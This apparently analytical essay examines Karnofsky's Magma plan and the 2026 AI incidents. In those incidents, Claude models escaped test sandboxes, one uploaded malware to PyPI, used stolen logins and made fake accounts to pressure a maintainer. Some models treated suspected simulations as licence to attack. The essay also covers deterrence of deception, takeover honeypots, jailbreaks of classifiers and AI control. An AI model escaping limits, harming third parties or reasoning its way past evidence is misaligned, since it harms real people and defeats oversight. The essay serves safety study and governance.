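Karnofsky argues that Magma's checks don't have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce what a system gains from it. He also suggests that Magma punish kinds of misconduct that are hard to detect especially heavily. The two researchers weren't convinced.

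A simplified example shows why. Suppose a system gets a task it can't complete honestly. Giving up earns nothing. Faking the result earns a reward of 1 if nobody notices and a penalty of *L* if somebody does. If Magma catches a share *p* of fakes, the expected value of faking is

(1 − *p*) − *pL*,

so faking stops paying when *L* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If Magma catches half the fakes, the penalty only has to exceed the reward. If it catches 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 times the reward.

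Large penalties can discourage honest work if Magma sometimes punishes it by mistake. If honest work normally earns 1, and Magma wrongly punishes a share *q* of it with a penalty of *L*, the expected value of honest work is (1 − *q*) − *qL*. With a penalty of 19, this falls below zero once *q* is more than 5%, and the system does better to attempt nothing. If Magma caught only 1% of fakes, it would need a penalty of more than 99 and would have to wrongly punish less than 1% of honest work.

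Magma would also have to know its detection rate. Suppose it thinks it catches half of all fakes and sets the penalty at 2 to be safe. If it actually catches 5%, faking is still worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, almost as much as if there were no penalty. A capable system might be better than Magma at predicting which fakes Magma will miss. The calculation also assumes that the system pursues reward. Training could produce one that pursues something else, and a penalty might not deter it at all.

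The researchers seem right that a low detection rate is a poor deterrent by itself, but it could still alert Magma to a problem. If Magma has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20, and one clear case might be enough to make it stop and investigate. This fails if every attempt exploits the same blind spot, or if the system waits for a single opportunity that is worth the risk. The wait would give Magma more time, but Magma could easily mistake it for good behaviour.

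In Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 incidents, two models responded differently to having their actions blocked. One of Anthropic's safeguards, which blocks dangerous actions one at a time, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in a limited number of reruns the model often tried something similar after a block. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, generally gave up its attack. Blocking an action is milder than penalising it in training, but Magma shouldn't assume that a high chance of failure will discourage every model.

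### Looking for trouble

Magma needs tests that could reveal a problem its training has hidden. Karnofsky suggests taking work that has already passed the normal checks, such as a piece of AI-written code, and spending 100 times the usual effort examining some of it. Magma should also consider using its methods for reading a model's internal state only for testing, not for training. A model that was never penalized in training for what those methods found has had less opportunity to learn to fool them.

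He also proposes tempting a system with a virtual world that it could seize and rearrange as it liked. Magma would commit to spending $10 million on running the world whatever the system did, then shut down both the world and the system, without penalizing a takeover. A system that wanted power might then seize the world, since behaving well would bring it nothing except a hope that some later AI would reward it. One of the two researchers doubted that this would work on a very advanced system, although he expected such systems to arrive late enough that the disagreement might not matter much.

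If the tests find problematic behaviour, Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, look for fundamentally better ones, and warn others, rather than just train the behaviour away and move on. Karnofsky imagines a careless laboratory that corrects each fault as it appears until a moderately capable system escapes and leaves security holes for its more capable successors.

Weaker systems might also help Magma learn how misconduct changes with a model's size, the quality of its supervision and the amount of adversarial training. Karnofsky hoped for something like "scaling laws for alignment" that would show which kinds of systems are most dangerous. He expected these laws to be more useful for identifying danger than for proving safety, because the most capable systems are the least safe to experiment on.

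### What the 2026 incidents revealed about tests

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

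Testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never given a model an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting signs of whether the target was real. Karnofsky worries about this sort of gap, although in this case Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to conceal what it did or pursued any goal beyond its assigned task.

Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that the internet was real. Somewhat stronger evidence barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real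 system. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Anthropic then tested several models in simulated versions of these situations:

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out of the test environment in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
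| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and did much better on both measures, so the figures don't show that misconduct simply rises with capability. But Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. The figures can't be used to predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates similar conditions.

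Training choices probably explain part of the difference. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept failure when a task was impossible. Staff found the other version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released that one. The company now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake. Magma would be similarly tempted to drop any safety measure that made its system more annoying, particularly if its tests showed that dropping it did little harm.

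The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that in the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

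*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad. This is a problem for Karnofsky's hopes about honesty, because a model may answer truthfully when asked the right question and still act as if it had never considered the matter.

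The institute's tests have given mixed results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. This is mildly reassuring about the danger Magma fears most, but a model that hid its sabotage well could have produced the same result.

### When a model suspects a test

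Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test. If the models did recognise it, they may behave worse outside tests.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model would have stopped at a real target. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had wrongly judged the real internet to be simulated, so Magma couldn't safely dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

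These results also complicate the case for adversarial training. Karnofsky hoped that a model that suspected a trap would behave well to avoid a penalty. But Mythos 5 treated its suspicion as a reason that attacking was acceptable. Anthropic thinks its models may be inclined to believe they are in a simulation because so much of their training is simulated. Teaching a model that temptations are usually fake will help only if the model also learns that harmful actions are wrong even in a simulation.

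### Protecting the weights

Magma's security has to prevent theft and stop its own AI systems from escaping. Both tasks get harder as the model becomes more valuable to steal and better at finding weaknesses. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If Magma limited all data leaving the computers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying them would take about three months, giving staff a much better chance of noticing. This limit would do little to protect training methods, since an employee could memorize the main ideas.

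Some protections need to be in place before the dangerous model exists. AI might quickly find and fix individual security holes, but Karnofsky expected a secure operating system to take much longer to develop. Magma should also consider keeping models in training off the internet, work out which employees could be blackmailed or manipulated, and avoid giving a system a whole project when it would be enough for the system to write a guide that people can check.

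The 2026 incidents show the value of several layers of protection, since neither Anthropic nor AISI could have relied on the model to respect its boundaries. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It has since set up monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed its own incident through unusual data transfers.

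### Publishing evidence of danger

Karnofsky wants Magma to publish concrete demonstrations of the risk, such as an AI system exploiting a security hole or manipulating its supervisors. These could persuade rivals to take more care and governments to support a slowdown. He also wants Magma to publish cases where a system was predicted to misbehave but didn't.

Anthropic did some of this in July, when *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the break-ins the company had found so far and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment. In September, Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 attack and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, broad access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks.

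Doing this embarrassed the company, which makes the evidence more believable. But it had already notified the organisations affected, so the incidents might have become public anyway. Magma would face a harder choice if only its own staff knew about a dangerous result.

### Sharing selectively

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous often also reveals what it can do. A demonstration that it can break into a well-defended network may convince a government to act, but a careless rival may also learn from it what to build. Karnofsky suggests sharing different things with different people. Magma should keep its weights secret. It can be freer with findings that mainly make systems safer, such as a common security hole, since even a careless developer might use them. Material that helps with safety but would also help others build dangerous systems could go privately to developers that take the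 risk seriously.

He doesn't say how Magma would decide who counts as cautious. The company has an interest in trusting its friends and in calling a discovery dangerous when it is only profitable. Its choices would be easier to trust if outsiders could examine what it withholds.

Suppose a model that Magma hasn't released finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Magma could tell its government first, so that the most sensitive networks have time to prepare. It could then tell the public which other methods are still safe, without naming the weak algorithm or giving details of the attack.

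The government could also have its own experts check the discovery and publicly confirm that it was real, so that people wouldn't have to rely entirely on Magma's word.

This would be about as good a case for selective sharing as Magma could expect. People could protect themselves by switching to a safe method without knowing how the attack works, so Magma could publish the remedy and keep the attack secret. Alignment research is seldom this easy to share selectively, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

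Even here, secrecy would offer only temporary protection. Other developers would learn from the warning that there was something to find, and a rival with a similar model might find it independently. Some organisations would also take much longer than others to change their cryptography. Until they finished, their safety would depend partly on less careful developers not making the same discovery.

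## What can a trusted system do about less careful rivals?

Phase 2 begins once Magma has a system that is transformative and, as far as anyone can tell, reliably aligned. Less careful developers can still cause a catastrophe with their own systems, but Magma can now assign a very large number of capable AI workers to preventing one. As in the earlier break-even example, deploying them makes sense only if they reduce the danger from other developers enough.

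Magma has made a catastrophe unlikely for particular systems in particular uses, but each more capable system will bring a new alignment problem. Karnofsky therefore avoids describing this as solving alignment, and Magma continues its Phase 1 work on security, deals and shared safety methods while the trusted system takes on new jobs.

### Defensive deployment

A trusted system's first job is to align its successor, because rivals will eventually match Magma's current system, and an older system may be unable to stop a newer one. The same research could make safety cheaper for everybody. Fewer developers will skip the extra work if Magma gives away a method that adds 1% to the cost of a system instead of 10%. IAIA could then require any system above a certain level of ability to do at least as well in alignment tests as one trained with the best known methods.

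The system can also find and repair security holes. A misaligned AI that tries to copy itself onto other computers or steal money will usually need to exploit flaws in other people's software. Magma could sell or give away a product that finds these flaws first, and IAIA might be able to require security audits, including of governments. Better security at other laboratories would also make their models harder to steal.

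A trusted system can also defend against less careful rivals by competing with them. Suppose a misaligned system escapes and tries to pay for computing power by writing software. If it is the only advanced AI, it can undercut every human programmer. If Magma's system already does such work at a low price, the escaped system will earn little, and so will a company that hopes to fund reckless research by selling an unsafe product. A misaligned system would also find it harder to win allies among people who already have good AI help. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might offer its products only to countries that let IAIA monitor their AI projects.

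Magma could have its system search public data and data from Magma's products for signs of misaligned AI at work, and Magma could then expose and obstruct that AI. If IAIA had enough authority, it might require monitoring systems elsewhere too, although Karnofsky expects the details to be hard to work out. The system could also advise Magma and IAIA on strategy, such as where the next dangers are likely to come from and which laboratories should merge.

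These jobs require different amounts of trust. If the system reports a security hole, an engineer can test whether the attack works. Nobody can test merger advice that way, and a subtly misaligned system could do far more harm by giving it. Magma could therefore start some of its defensive work before it trusted its system very much.

### A lead that sustains itself

Karnofsky hopes that defensive deployment will become a loop. Cautious developers release powerful, safe systems before anyone has a dangerous one of similar ability. Customers and governments adopt these systems widely because they regard them as safe, which brings the developers money and computing power. The developers use both, along with the systems themselves, to build safe, more capable systems, and so they stay ahead.

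He gives three ways the loop could break. Alignment methods that worked at first may fail on more advanced systems. Offence may have such an advantage over defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. Incautious developers may also invest more and pull ahead.

Whether safe systems can protect the world from dangerous ones depends on the offence-defence balance and on how fast each side's resources grow. Let *k* be the resources that safe systems need for each unit of resources behind dangerous ones. Suppose *k* is 3 and the cautious side starts with ten times the incautious side's resources. If the cautious side's resources double every nine months and the incautious side's double every six, the advantage halves every 18 months and drops below 3 after about 31 months. If *k* were 20, the cautious side couldn't protect the world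 even at the start.

An alignment failure could be worse, because it can move resources from the cautious side to the other. Suppose Magma holds six of the cautious side's ten units and wrongly trusts a new system with all six. The cautious side's ten-to-one advantage becomes a four-to-seven disadvantage. Karnofsky expects several of Magma's Phase 1 safety methods, including AI debate and adversarial training, to weaken as systems improve. He also thinks there could be only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI, though AI researchers might get a lot done in that time.

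If the loop breaks, Karnofsky would consider coercive measures against dangerous projects.

### Could a few dangerous systems defeat many safe ones?

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that they could. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the terms used above, Byrnes thinks *k* could be very high.

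Byrnes points out that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An AI that spreads an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect people everywhere. Safe systems also obey the law, respect other people's property and wait for approval, restrictions that dangerous systems ignore. People may well refuse to approve the plans that would work, because reliable protection could require frightening powers over everyone, including the innocent.

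Karnofsky replied in 2023 that this was possible but shouldn't be expected by default. Fairly capable people who want to cause widespread destruction, even at great personal sacrifice, occasionally turn up, and none has managed anything like this. Individuals have done enormous damage by gathering followers and especially by controlling governments, but that is a very different method. He had heard specific proposals for how an AI might do it and found none convincing. He also thought that if aligned systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, a relatively small number of human survivors might be enough to stop the misaligned systems, and that a misaligned system with poor odds of eventual success would be less likely to attack.

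The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because no terrorist could copy himself a million times or knew as much as all virologists combined, as an AI might. Defenders would have the same advantages, but they might also need factories, vaccines and public consent, and getting those takes longer than thinking. The point about survivors isn't very reassuring either, because most people could still die. Karnofsky's argument about deterrence is better, but it applies only to a system that wants to achieve something afterwards. Deterrence wouldn't stop a person who wanted destruction for its own sake and had an obedient AI to help.

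The balance probably differs between fields. Suppose a program has 1,000 security holes and Magma's system helps the program's owner fix 990 of them. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. This is the asymmetry that worries Byrnes. But the calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find holes independently. If a rival's system is similar to Magma's, it will mostly find the same holes, so a defender who searches first can close most of the holes the attacker would have found. A head start is very valuable in software, as long as people install the repairs. Byrnes's argument is stronger in biology, because nobody can patch the human body against every possible virus.

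### A powerful system that only predicts

Magma might not be able to safely hand out its first powerful system. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues plan for a model that only predicts. Its users describe a situation, and the model predicts what they would observe in it. To get alignment research, they might describe a world in which talented people have worked on the problem for years without AI help, and ask what those people would publish.

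If a malign superintelligence plausibly exists in the situation described, the model might predict text written by it, and an accurate prediction could reproduce its attempts to manipulate the reader. This risk grows with the size of the advance requested. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance to people producing a certain modest advance and a 0.1% chance to a malign AI producing the same text. If the text appears, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 1%. For a complete solution to alignment, people's chance might be only 0.1%. If the AI's chance stayed the same, the chance that it wrote the text would rise to 50%.

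Hubinger and colleagues use a set of risks from earlier work by Lucassen and others. "Timeout risk" is the chance that the leader does too little and someone else causes a catastrophe, much like Karnofsky's inaction risk. "Simulation risk" is the chance that the model predicts a manipulative superintelligence. The model could also cause a catastrophe in some other way, for example because it was really a deceptive agent. Asking the model a bolder question reduces timeout risk but increases simulation risk, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that asking directly for a plan to save the world would be worth it.

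The main proposed use of trusted systems is alignment research, but they could also help with less careful rivals. A predictive model could warn a company that its new AI would ruin the world. People couldn't trust a prediction that everything would look fine, because a hostile AI might fake the evidence, but they probably could trust a prediction of visible ruin. The leader could also use short-range predictions to find arguments that would persuade rivals to slow down, although this could backfire if the arguments were convincing but false. Or it could sell predictions about unrelated technologies and spend the money on safety, or on hiring researchers away from work on more capable AI.

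They expect the leader to do all this gradually. Even an early model that only imitated one researcher could be useful if it always imitated how that person works on their best days.

The main difference from Karnofsky's plan is that the leader can't spread such a model through the economy. The model's safety depends on what it is asked, and even a team member who asked about his great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year he plans to retire, might receive manipulative text. Rivals would probably copy the leader's expensive training method, but they could try careless questions at almost no cost. The leader would therefore need very disciplined staff, and would have to use its model to do something transformative before others had one. It would get much less of the benefit that Karnofsky expects from wide adoption. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties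 with their approach, though they are optimistic that someone can find a workable strategy.

### Project Glasswing

The closest real case of defensive deployment began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program".

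According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than partners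 received.

Epoch AI couldn't establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on searching. In curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The review suggested that the model's practical advantage might come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Both save human time, and the model can often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it.

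### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The time people needed to check and fix flaws soon became the main limit. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. People checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved one of those ratings. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

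The backlog grew over the summer. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, published a critical count of the findings and fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. It had gained 11,813 findings since 8 September but only 15 fixes.

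These figures understate how many flaws people fixed. The ledger covers only open-source projects, not the partners' own code. Anthropic also updates it infrequently, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Many of the findings may also turn out to be minor or not flaws at all. Curl's maintainers, for example, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanning service. But even ten times as many fixes as the ledger shows would have dealt with less than 6% of the findings.

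VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That is possible, but successful defence could also explain the low number, because a flaw is hard to exploit once its owner has fixed it.

The partners' own code may account for much more of the benefit. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Verified flaws may not have been fixed, but companies can move quickly when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Who has to make the repair seems to matter at least as much as how well the model finds flaws.

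Magma would face the same limit in Phase 2 unless people let its system do the repairs too. AI can write patches, but The Hacker News notes that these can introduce new security risks, so someone has to review them. If maintainers trusted the system enough to install its patches without review, they could work through the backlog much faster, but a misaligned system could then easily put its own flaws into the world's software. Anthropic has so far put more money into the human side. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to pay for patching, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

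### How long the head start lasted

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, ordinary progress would have reached its level around November 2026. The confidence interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

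It is hard to say when a rival caught up. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were very close in general ability by November, so Anthropic's advantage in security had probably shrunk a lot too. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared around October or November. This date may matter more to defenders, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

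The average fix took two weeks, so seven months was long enough to repair almost any single flaw but not to clear the queue. If Magma waited until Phase 2 to help other organisations prepare for a large number of repairs, its planned lead of 6 to 24 months could also run out before they finished them.

### How the case differs from Phase 2

Mythos Preview was not transformative, and Anthropic was mainly worried about people misusing a similar model, not about misaligned AI. Anthropic also lacked good grounds to trust the model family. In June, it reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour in the successor, Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8. It disclosed the Mythos 5 break-ins only later. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version was better at finding flaws and less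 likely to escape from its test environment, but only in controlled tests.

The partners could benefit from these models anyway because they could check the results. Glasswing is therefore better evidence that defensive work can start during Phase 1 than that Karnofsky's whole loop will work. It tested whether an AI can find security holes, but not whether it can align its successor or give sound strategic advice.

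### A safe system in the wrong hands

Even if Magma's system is perfectly aligned with its users, some of them will want to use it to do harm. A system that can help design a vaccine may be able to help a terrorist design a virus, and a government could use an obedient system to stay in power permanently. Karnofsky discusses this only briefly because he thinks people have explored it much less than misalignment.

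He suggests two remedies. One is to control where the most capable systems operate, so that they work mostly under proper oversight and in countries whose governments won't use them for totalitarian ends. The other is to design the systems to refuse to help with illegal or especially dangerous work. They could restrict some users less than others, just as a background check can determine which weapons a person may buy.

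Somebody still has to decide what the system should refuse. Research on clean energy can be relevant to weapons, for example, but refusing to help with it would be a serious loss. Refusals may also be easy to remove. An AI researcher suggested to Karnofsky that a developer could fairly easily train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that others could undo that training. This remedy therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

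Anthropic used versions of both remedies on 9 June, when it released two products based on the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking, went only to Glasswing partners at first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

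The classifiers block attackers, but they also hinder defensive deployment, because an ordinary company that wants to secure its own software gets the weaker model too. Fable 5 could still help with Karnofsky's loop by earning money for the next generation of models, but its general release did little to spread the new security abilities to defenders.

The safeguards also can't block everything. Anthropic said outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for a wide range of requests. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

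According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed to be worried about a narrow jailbreak that was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

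Defenders should ask models to find and fix flaws, but the same list of flaws would help an attacker. A classifier often can't distinguish the two from the request alone, so the developer needs to know who is asking. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted. The Hacker News reports that in a test with 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 still blocked 46 at the most restricted level. At the next level, for people authorised to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring for those users.

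Vetting is more likely to fail as more people receive access. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use the model. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing in June, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 18%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. If Magma shares its system that widely, it should expect some misuse, and it will need defences that work against an attacker with the same system.

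## Who may stop other projects, and by what means?

Safe systems may fail to contain dangerous ones even if Magma vets its customers carefully. Someone would then have to stop careless developers from building or deploying their systems, and a private company has no authority to do that. Karnofsky assigns this role to governments, advised by IAIA, the hypothetical monitoring body.

### What IAIA would do

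Karnofsky named the International AI Agency (IAIA) after the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, but left open what kind of organisation the IAIA would be. It could be a private charity that monitors only the developers that consent, or a treaty-backed agency with the power to inspect the others too.

In either form, IAIA would try to track how close every major project was to transformative AI and what its developer was doing about safety. It would also watch for systems that could do no more than speed up AI research, because they might soon lead to transformative ones.

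IAIA would start with private discussions and public statements. It might endorse careful developers, which would help them recruit, and perhaps get them priority access to computing power if the big cloud companies cooperated. If a developer refused audits or neglected safety, IAIA could recommend that governments penalise it or close it down, or could order this itself if the law allowed.

IAIA would also look for deals. For example, two rivals might each use chips that the other could monitor or even shut down. Karnofsky compares this to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let one another fly surveillance aircraft over their territory. However, the United States and Russia had both left the treaty by the time he wrote.

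Karnofsky imagines that IAIA's main power would be its reputation. It would employ the best people and give advice good enough that governments normally followed it. He mostly doesn't imagine a body that must respond to a specified event in a specified way. Laws could speed up governments' response. For example, Congress might authorise the president in advance to act on an IAIA recommendation.

He wanted the agency to be able to adapt, which makes sense when nobody knows what the first dangerous system will look like. But a good reputation takes years to earn, and a government can ignore advice it dislikes. A developer that IAIA wanted to close would also ask why its competitors were still open, and IAIA could answer more clearly if it had a fixed rule.

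IAIA looks weakest as a charity. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several forms of governance. It concludes that arrangements below the level of the state are common and reduce some risks, but aren't enough when the rewards for harmful behaviour outweigh other people's disapproval, which it expects to be the case with AI. IAIA's endorsement might sway a developer with little to gain from carelessness, but probably not one that expected to win the race.

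### A treaty with fixed limits

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies much more on fixed rules. Its members would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and members could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans.

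Inspectors can count chips without judging anyone's motives or safety methods, so a chip limit would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful. But fixed limits go out of date as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months, then after four years 16 chips could do what takes 1,024 today. That may be one reason the draft also restricts research that endangers verification. Enforcing that restriction means monitoring people as well as chips, through interviews and whistleblowers.

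The two bodies also have different aims. IAIA would let a careful developer continue, and would even help it, whereas the treaty would presumably stop everyone, including Magma.

### What exists in late 2026

Several organisations already do parts of IAIA's work:

| IAIA's job | Who does some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know how close each project is to dangerous AI | METR, which has studied Anthropic's internal data | Similar access to every major developer, including those in China |
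| Test for dangerous behaviour | AISI, METR and the developers themselves | The power to stop a developer whose system fails |
| Halt a dangerous project | The US government, which got Anthropic to switch off two models in June | A procedure for judging misalignment, and authority over projects abroad |
| Broker deals between rivals | Developers, which propose limits to one another in public | A neutral party that can check whether they keep their promises |

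The evaluators know a lot about a few models but can't stop anyone. The US government can stop a model, but it used that power in response to what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. A few mistakes like that would ruin a body that depended on its reputation.

Amodei's proposed law would combine knowledge of AI projects with the power to stop them within one country, but nobody would yet do the same across borders. Intelligence agencies may know a good deal about both American and Chinese projects, but neither country would treat the other's spies as a neutral source.

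In 2022 Karnofsky thought people should already be preparing for something like IAIA. They could work out how to monitor projects and judge how dangerous a system was, and train specialists whom both laboratories and governments would trust. He thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator. He hoped that the leading companies would first commit to voluntary tests, that newer ones would feel pressure to join, and that governments would then copy what worked and hire the people who ran it.

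The testers that the plan calls for now exist. But the plan also depends on companies keeping their commitments until a law replaces them, and Anthropic has already dropped an important one.

### Drastic measures

If Magma or IAIA concluded that someone was about to deploy a catastrophic system and that milder measures would not contain it, IAIA would urge governments to suppress AI development or deployment, either everywhere or only in the dangerous projects. Karnofsky allows for any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. In 2023 he added that the United States might do much of this without a treaty, since it has already used threats and cyberwarfare to coerce other countries.

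His precedents are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and ozone-damaging chemicals. These precedents are only partly encouraging. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite great efforts to stop them. Manufacturers gave up those chemicals fairly easily because they had substitutes, but a country that gave up transformative AI would have no comparable substitute.

The specialised chips used to train advanced AI are a convenient bottleneck. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, points out that training takes many of these chips, that inspectors can detect and count them in large numbers, and that only a few companies can make them. This could change if training became more efficient or more countries learned to make the chips. An agreement would work only if violations could be detected and stopped within the "breakout time", which is how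 long a country would need to do something forbidden once it decided to cheat. If inspectors took three months to notice a secret data centre and governments took another three to respond, a breakout time of five months would be too short.

The same survey suggests that the US might halt its own developers first and use their lead to negotiate a wider halt. This would be a considerable sacrifice for the US, and would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. But it would work only with a long enough lead. If China's best models are about three months behind, as the public ones appear to be, the US would have very little time to negotiate and set up inspections. With a small lead, according to the survey, China would probably have to stop at the same time.

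#### Alarming a government safely

Karnofsky worries that a government, once warned, might try to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do. If Magma told officials that a competitor was months away from a system that could overpower every government, some officials would want that system for their own country.

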